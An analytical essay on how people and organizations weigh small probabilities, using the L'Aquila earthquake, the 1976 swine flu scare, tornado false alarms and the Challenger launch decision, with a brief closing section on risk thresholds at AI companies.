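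Spending $50 to protect a life worth $1 million makes sense if the person's chance of dying that day is above 1 in 20,000. The earthquake probability needed to justify that spending depends on the share of people the earthquake would kill. Suppose it would kill 5 percent of those in the weakest buildings, a made-up figure. In the city as a whole, there were 309 deaths among about 70,000 residents, or about 0.44 percent.

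| Who leaves | Trigger if a life is worth $1 million | Trigger if a life is worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| People in the weakest buildings | 0.1% a day | 0.01% a day |
| The whole city | 1.1% a day | 0.11% a day |

The standard forecasts of 0.005 and 0.01 percent were far too low to justify evacuating the whole city at either value per life. For the weakest buildings, the answer is less clear than the 2010 conclusion suggests, because the case against moving their residents depends on a low value per life. At $10 million per life, the value used earlier in the example about human extinction, the higher forecast just reaches the trigger for moving those residents.

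The probability that justifies an evacuation also depends on how long people must stay away. A volcano study, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, calculated this threshold for parts of Auckland, New Zealand. With a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, leaving for one month would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.3 percent, and leaving for three months at about 0.8 percent. The L'Aquila swarm had already lasted three months, and nobody knew when it would stop.

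The method sometimes supports evacuation. In *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016) applied it to an imagined magnitude 6.6 earthquake in Basel, Switzerland, and found that evacuating the city center would be justified if a shock of magnitude 5.5 or more came first.

### When a low probability rises sharply

Jordan and colleagues' panel had to deal with this situation, in which a risk has multiplied but remains small. The short-term probability of a large earthquake can vary by a factor of hundreds or thousands and still stay below 1 percent a day. An authority that turns these probabilities into yes-or-no predictions will either raise many false alarms or miss most large earthquakes.

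The panel therefore advised authorities to publish the actual probabilities regularly, through an official source, instead of waiting for a crisis. People would get used to the risk rising and falling, and rumors and amateur predictions would be less likely to spread. The panel also advised authorities to set alert levels in advance, based where possible on costs and benefits, and to keep testing their forecasts against what happens. It considered strict building codes and the strengthening of old buildings the most effective ways to prevent deaths. Italy's 2004 hazard map had already placed L'Aquila in one of the country's most dangerous zones, so there was reason to strengthen its houses even without the swarm.

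California had used alert levels since 1991. They refer to the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more on the southern San Andreas fault within three days:

| Level | Probability | Use by the time of the panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 to 1% | Common, with no formal alert |
| C | 1 to 5% | About ten alerts |
| B | 5 to 25% | Reached twice |
| A | Above 25% | Never reached |

Two weeks before the L'Aquila disaster, an earthquake swarm near the southern end of California's San Andreas fault included a magnitude 4.8 shock. The state's expert council met within four hours. It advised the state's emergency agency that the chance of a major earthquake might have risen to between 1 and 5 percent for the next several days, and would then fall quickly. No major earthquake followed. The advice took a full day to reach the agency's local offices, and the state made no formal public announcement.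 But when people asked, council members could tell them the range of probabilities and when the danger was expected to end, and the people of L'Aquila were told neither.

The advice to tie alert levels to costs and benefits has been hard to follow. More than a decade later, *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (Azarbakht and Douglas, 2022) reported that there was still no comprehensive framework for acting on such forecasts.

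### Why outcomes mislead

In a 1988 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge a doctor's decision to operate on a patient. The students knew the risk of death, and it was the same in every version of the story. They still rated the decision as better when the patient survived, a mistake called *outcome bias*.

Both scares damaged the careers of people involved. Califano removed Sencer as head of the CDC in February 1977, partly because the swine flu program had weakened his position. In October 2012 an Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015. The charge concerned a poor assessment of the risk and false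 reassurance, not a failure to predict an earthquake. That is a fair complaint, but it is hard to imagine a trial if the swarm had died away.

The absence of a pandemic in 1976 is very weak evidence about whether the experts' estimates were sound. If the chance of a pandemic was between 2 and 20 percent, as they estimated, there was an 80 to 98 percent chance that none would come. The L'Aquila earthquake is stronger evidence, because it was 45 times as likely under the 0.45 percent forecast as under the 0.01 percent one. But researchers chose to study that swarm because a disaster followed it, and they fitted the higher forecast afterward. A fair test would also include all the similar swarms that were not followed by a large earthquake.

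The two scares also differed in their probabilities, not only in their outcomes. The American experts had in mind a probability of 2 to 20 percent over a flu season. At L'Aquila, the higher of the standard forecasts comes to about 0.07 percent over a week, roughly 30 to 300 times lower. It was reasonable to take an expensive precaution against the flu and not against the earthquake.

Given what people knew at the time, the central decision in each case was therefore defensible. Making the vaccine was sensible at 2 percent, and so was not evacuating L'Aquila. But officials made mistakes beyond those decisions. Ford's government committed itself in March to vaccinating everyone, when it could have waited for six months of evidence. De Bernardinis said there was no danger when the probability was merely low. He could have said, with little disruption, that the risk had risen and that people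 in old stone houses might want to sleep elsewhere for a few nights. Organizations often treat small risks as zero, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Punishing people for outcomes also distorts later warnings. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany left their homes overnight because of an earthquake warning that proved false. The head of the Civil Protection Department blamed the verdict. His spokeswoman thought scientists who believed a risk lay between zero and 40 percent would now report 40 to protect themselves. Officials can't use a probability threshold sensibly if their advisers have inflated the estimate out of fear.

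### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Many officials hesitate to act on small probabilities because they expect to lose the public's trust if the alarm proves false. The swine flu program is a harsh test of that expectation because it was a false alarm that also injured people. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was probably small, though they admitted that nobody had good information. The damage was much clearer in Washington, where politicians, journalists and doctors remembered the program as a fiasco. When the government later proposed a permanent flu program, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu".

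Tornado warnings provide the best evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths, because the United States issues thousands of warnings and about three in four are false. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal.

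Issuing fewer warnings reduces false alarms, but it also means missing more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that these two effects on casualties were about equal, so the weather service couldn't have reduced casualties by warning more or less often. Better forecasts would have helped, because they reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes.

Surveys of how people respond to warnings have produced conflicting results. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no such link, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to protect themselves. Both teams found that residents had little idea how many false alarms their county had, which makes it hard to explain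 how the true rate could change their behavior. Perhaps people learn from a few memorable warnings, or places with many false alarms differ in some other way that the studies missed. The research suggests that false alarms do make people less likely to respond in some places, but that the effect is too inconsistent to justify keeping quiet about a serious risk.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, also from 2015, suggests that stating the probability of an event is a simple way to get people to heed warnings. Participants used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. They trusted the advice less, and followed it less often, when it produced more false alarms, but moderate reductions in false alarms made little difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, leading them to follow the advice more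 often and make better decisions.

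## The Challenger launch and why organizations treat small probabilities as zero

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced it to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights. On a call the night before the launch, they advised NASA to wait for warmer weather, but they had no numbers to give when someone asked for them.

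### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of how likely NASA was to lose a shuttle and its crew on a given flight. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

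For the shuttle's main engines alone, Feynman reported four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers therefore disagreed among themselves too, and the manufacturer's were about 33 times as optimistic as NASA's own.

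The booster estimates could be checked against the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, and that very careful inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the other rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman had already allowed for the safety gained from extra care, and he doubted that any amount of care could reduce the failure rate to 1 in 1,000.

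The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 seems to have begun as the word "remote." *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) says that NASA's risk assessors first graded dangers verbally and later assigned a number to each grade. "Frequent" became 1 in 100 and "remote" became 1 in 100,000.

Even if "remote" was right for each part, it couldn't have been right for the whole shuttle. More than 700 parts were in the same danger category as the boosters. If each of 700 parts independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance that at least one would do so was about 0.7 percent, or 1 in 140. For the total to be 1 in 100,000, each part would have had to fail less than once in 70 million flights.

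The shuttle's record before the Challenger launch couldn't settle the disagreement. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. The chance of such a run was about 79 percent (0.99²⁴) under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and almost 100 percent under the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The run was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure. A first loss on the 25th flight was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' figure. By the end of the program, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68.

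### How damage became acceptable

Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. After some flights, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a ring or blown soot past it. On one flight the gas eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only after engineers cut into it to a depth of one full radius, so officials said there was a safety factor of three.

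Feynman thought this misused the term "safety factor." If a new bridge cracks under its normal load, it has no safety factor, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam. The design didn't allow for any erosion of the O-rings, and nobody understood why the damage varied so much from flight to flight. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements used to derive it were twice what it predicted.

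The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade studying how NASA came to accept the damage. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she says she began with the common view that managers had broken rules to stay on schedule, but the archives changed her mind. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after severe O-ring damage, and the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it before each later flight. The waivers angered the Commission, but a waiver at NASA was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review, and Mulloy had followed the procedure.

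Vaughan found the same sequence again and again. Inspectors flagged damage as a possible danger, then engineers analyzed it and concluded the risk was acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which set a precedent for accepting similar damage, and gradually more of it. She calls this the *normalization of deviance*. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written many of the earlier risk assessments themselves.

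According to Vaughan, budget cuts and a crowded schedule had made compromising on safety a normal part of everyone's work. The warnings were also hard to interpret. After a flight with damage, engineers made a repair, and several flights without damage followed, which suggested that the repair had solved the problem. Once damage became frequent, people stopped finding it alarming.

A safe return with damage should have worried them more than it did. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the joint had a bad design. A bad design would destroy 1 shuttle in 20, and half of the flights that survived would show damage. A sound design would never destroy a shuttle and would show damage on 1 flight in 20. (These numbers are invented.) After one safe return with damage, the probability of a bad design is:

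(0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.51

The probability of a bad design rose from 10 to 51 percent even though the flight succeeded. A manager who recorded only that the crew returned safely would have lowered their estimate slightly.

Feynman compared flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette. Vaughan objects that nobody was knowingly gambling, because engineers had analyzed the damage before each flight and believed the result. She seems to be right about their state of mind, but Feynman's criticism of the safety factor holds even if they sincerely believed their analysis.

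Allinson objects that Vaughan lets people off too lightly. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct, and he thinks calling it a mistake hides who was responsible. He quotes her own finding that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system". He adds that Thiokol's design had ranked last of four on engineering when NASA chose it, and that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. In his view, a launch that the best-informed engineers opposed can't be called routine.

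Vaughan's account better explains the years of waivers, but Allinson has the stronger case about the final night, when managers heard an explicit objection and overrode it. His alternative, that NASA should have put safety first, is hard to use as a rule. Taken literally, it would have stopped every flight, and otherwise it doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

Another weakness in Vaughan's theory is that she developed it from a program that ended in disaster. Organizations often accept small deviations, usually without harm, and one case can't show how often the habit is dangerous. NASA did repeat the pattern in 2003, when foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the official investigation echoed the findings on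 Challenger. This isn't fully independent support, because Vaughan sat on the investigating board, but it is hard to blame the managers of 1986 for a second disaster 17 years later.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous launch, when more soot had blown past them than on any other flight. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of his engineers, explained that cold rubber is stiff and might seal the joint too slowly. He later compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

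According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also blown past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that there had been much more soot on the cold flight. Neither side could settle whether cold mattered by looking at two damaged flights. They needed to compare how often damage occurred at each temperature, counting the undamaged flights as well.

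George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation, and Thiokol told NASA it could launch.

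Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. The night before the launch, according to Lund's testimony, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Feynman remarked at the hearing that no such proof was possible. Five of the seals held at launch, so a claim that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

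Demanding proof of failure raised the probability needed to trigger a delay to almost 100 percent. The cost-loss rule would have set it far lower. Suppose a day's delay cost $1 million, losing the shuttle and its crew would cost $3 billion, and waiting for warmer weather would remove all the danger from the cold. Waiting would then be worthwhile if the cold raised the probability of losing the shuttle by more than 1 in 3,000. Boisjoly could have defended a higher figure than that without good data.

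Mulloy raised a more reasonable worry, that a permanent ban on launches below 53°F might keep NASA from launching until April. That would have been very expensive, but NASA could have postponed one launch without adopting a permanent rule.

The officials with final authority never heard about the argument. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he had decided not to tell them. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

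### Experiments on rare losses

NASA's managers may have made an error that most people make. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to imagine drawing a ball from an urn of 1,000. Drawing a blue ball meant losing points, and people could give up 1 point to insure against the loss. One urn had a single blue ball, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. Another had 250 blue balls, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. The average loss was 1 point in every urn, so insurance was equally good value in all of them. People bought more insurance against the frequent small losses than against the rare large ones, even though the usual purpose of insurance is to cover rare disasters.

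Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure* (2000), gave 118 students in Vienna nearly the same choices. He replaced points with money and described the risks as losses per thousand, without mentioning urns. The insurance cost 100 units of money, again equal to the average loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the urn game (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Students who chose insurance in Theil's version |
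|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 42% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28% |

His students did the opposite of what the original participants did, and he concluded that the original result was an artifact of the game's design. An earlier repetition had also reversed the original result. So these experiments don't show that people generally neglect rare disasters when told the odds and stakes plainly.

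Averages can also hide a split in how people respond to a small risk. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1 to 90 percent. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1 percent, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. When they raised the loss to $40, the split remained, even after 50 rounds of practice. If managers split the same way, an organization's response to a 1 percent risk may depend mostly on who is in charge.

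*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar split in an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people paid nothing, and those who did pay offered more. A vague warning can make individuals more cautious. At NASA, vagueness had the opposite effect, perhaps because the engineers had to defend their warning to people who wanted to launch.

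How people learn about a risk also matters. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unmarked buttons, one for each gamble, and each click drew a sample outcome from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

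One of the six problems closely resembles a decision about a precaution. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. The certain loss was the choice of 64 percent of those who read the odds, but only 28 percent of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

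Much of the difference came from small samples. The typical student clicked only 15 times per problem, split between two buttons. If an event has a 10 percent chance of appearing on each click, someone who clicks seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing it. Of the students who learned by clicking, 78 percent saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

People who read the odds tend to make the opposite error and give rare events too much weight. A manager who had watched 24 shuttle flights return safely and one who had read "1 in 100" in a report could react very differently to the same risk. Organizations mostly learn about their own dangers from experience, so they are more likely to give rare events too little weight.

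### A threshold for paying attention

The economist Howard Kunreuther spent decades studying why people who live on flood plains don't buy flood insurance. His explanation, which Slovic's group also considered, is that people treat any probability below some threshold of concern as zero. The government's disaster agency estimated that only 17 percent of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes a survey in which most homeowners expected no government help, and most seemed not to have considered how they would recover. This counts against the common assumption that uninsured homeowners are relying on a government bailout.

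Kunreuther and Pauly argue in *Neglecting Disaster* (2004) that such a threshold can be rational, because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her house is in serious danger. If it is, insurance would be worth $1,000 to her. Finding out is then worth $100 on average, so if it would take time she values at $200, she is better off not doing it.

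Kunreuther's remedy is to describe the risk over a longer period. A 1 percent chance of a flood each year sounds negligible, but the chance of at least one flood in 25 years is:

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22

Slovic and colleagues made the same point about seat belts in the 1980s, when fewer than one in five American motorists wore them. A driver's chance of dying on a single trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, it was about 1 percent, and the chance of a disabling injury was about one in three. People who thought about the lifetime figures were more willing to wear seat belts.

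*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether this effect fades with experience, as it might when most years pass without a flood. In six experiments with real money at stake, people who saw the probability over a longer period paid for protection more often, and kept doing so after repeated rounds in which they learned whether a loss had occurred. Very long periods worked less well because people focused less on the size of the probability.

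Stating a risk over a different period doesn't change whether a precaution is worth its cost. A homeowner who faces a 22 percent chance of a flood over 25 years also has to pay 25 years of premiums. The longer period only makes the probability large enough for people to consider, and people who already worry too much may then overspend.

The method suits organizations that take the same risk repeatedly. A 1 in 100 chance of losing a shuttle on each flight means a 63 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle over 100 flights. If an AI company releases 20 models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18 percent if the risks are independent. It could be as low as 1 percent if the risks all depend on the same hidden flaw.

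### How "3 percent" becomes "no"

An organization can treat a small probability as zero even if none of its members ignores it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 3 percent chance that a part has a serious defect.

She will probably write "unlikely" instead of "3 percent", because she has no data to defend a number. The flu advisers of 1976 kept their estimates private for much the same reason. Her manager can read "unlikely" as anything from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100,000. A rough range, such as 1 to 10 percent, would be easier to use, as long as her colleagues don't dismiss it because it's a judgment rather than a measurement.

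Doubts can also disappear in summaries. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. According to Vaughan, day-long arguments and thick packages of charts at the lowest level shrank to ten minutes and two pages at the top. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in "several inches of paper" from the Challenger reviews. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. If the people who write the summaries keep a given doubt 70 percent of the time, it survives three rounds of shortening about one time in three. A separate channel that takes serious dissent straight to the top, in the dissenter's own words, would avoid this.

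NASA's contractors had to sign a form certifying that their parts were ready to fly. An engineer with a 3 percent doubt can honestly sign, because the part is probably fine, but the next reader sees only a yes. If ten engineers each sign for a different part with a 3 percent doubt, and the doubts are independent, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one part is defective. If the form had a space for the probability of a defect, someone could calculate the combined risk.

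Deadlines make it harder to recover the lost number. Thiokol's engineers met to discuss the forecast at about 2:30 in the afternoon, 19 hours before the planned launch, and some of their charts were handwritten. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rings sprang back into shape. When time runs out, an organization tends to go ahead with its existing plan. Deciding in advance that an unresolved safety objection means a delay helps prevent this.

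Finally, the manager has to consider blame. If she delays the launch and the part is fine, everyone knows who caused the delay. If she goes ahead, there is a 97 percent chance that nothing happens. Suppose a needless delay would do one unit of damage to her career, and a disaster would do 20. She protects herself best by delaying only if the probability of a defect is above about 5 percent. If she expects to share the blame for a disaster equally with three others, that threshold rises to about 17 percent. Neither threshold depends on the value of the shuttle or the lives of its crew. An organization can bring her threshold closer to one based on those stakes by not punishing reasonable false alarms.

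### Evidence from AI companies

There is little direct evidence that any of this happens at AI companies. The Commission could demand NASA's documents and require its engineers to testify, but outsiders learn about AI companies mainly from system cards, risk reports and reviews the companies permitted. These give conclusions but rarely show how an estimate changed as it passed from testers to executives.

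Two of Anthropic's decisions are suggestive because each turned real doubt about whether a threshold had been crossed into an official "not crossed". Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2, without saying how close that figure was to the threshold. It also kept Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower level of protection despite inconclusive tests. Neither case shows that managers overruled the testers or that the decision was wrong.

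However, AI companies have also acted on doubts and warning signs instead of treating them as normal, as with the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026. OpenAI's "Critical" rating did soon become commonplace, which looks a little like the normalization of deviance. But OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in that time, and better safeguards are a legitimate reason to accept a more capable model. NASA, by contrast, kept waiving the launch constraint on the boosters without fixing the joint. An outsider can tell the two situations apart only by checking whether the safeguards work.

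### When ignoring a small risk is sensible

Neither people nor organizations can act on every small probability. Slovic and colleagues write that people have "a finite reservoir of concern", and that anyone who worried about every unlikely threat would get nothing done. The O-rings were one of hundreds of worries at NASA, and if it had stopped for every 1 percent risk, it would never have launched anything.

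Suppose a safety team receives 200 warnings a year, each with a 1 percent chance of being correct. About two will be correct, but the team can't tell in advance which ones. If each investigation takes one person two weeks, the team needs about eight people to investigate them all. Those eight salaries are justified if a missed warning could destroy a shuttle, but not if it would only delay a delivery.

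Limited attention is therefore a good reason to ignore some small risks, but not to choose which ones by probability alone. A 1 percent chance of losing a crew deserves more attention than a 50 percent chance of losing some equipment. One of NASA's booster managers told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because losing boosters at sea was expensive. With the joints, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings. That didn't have serious economic consequences."
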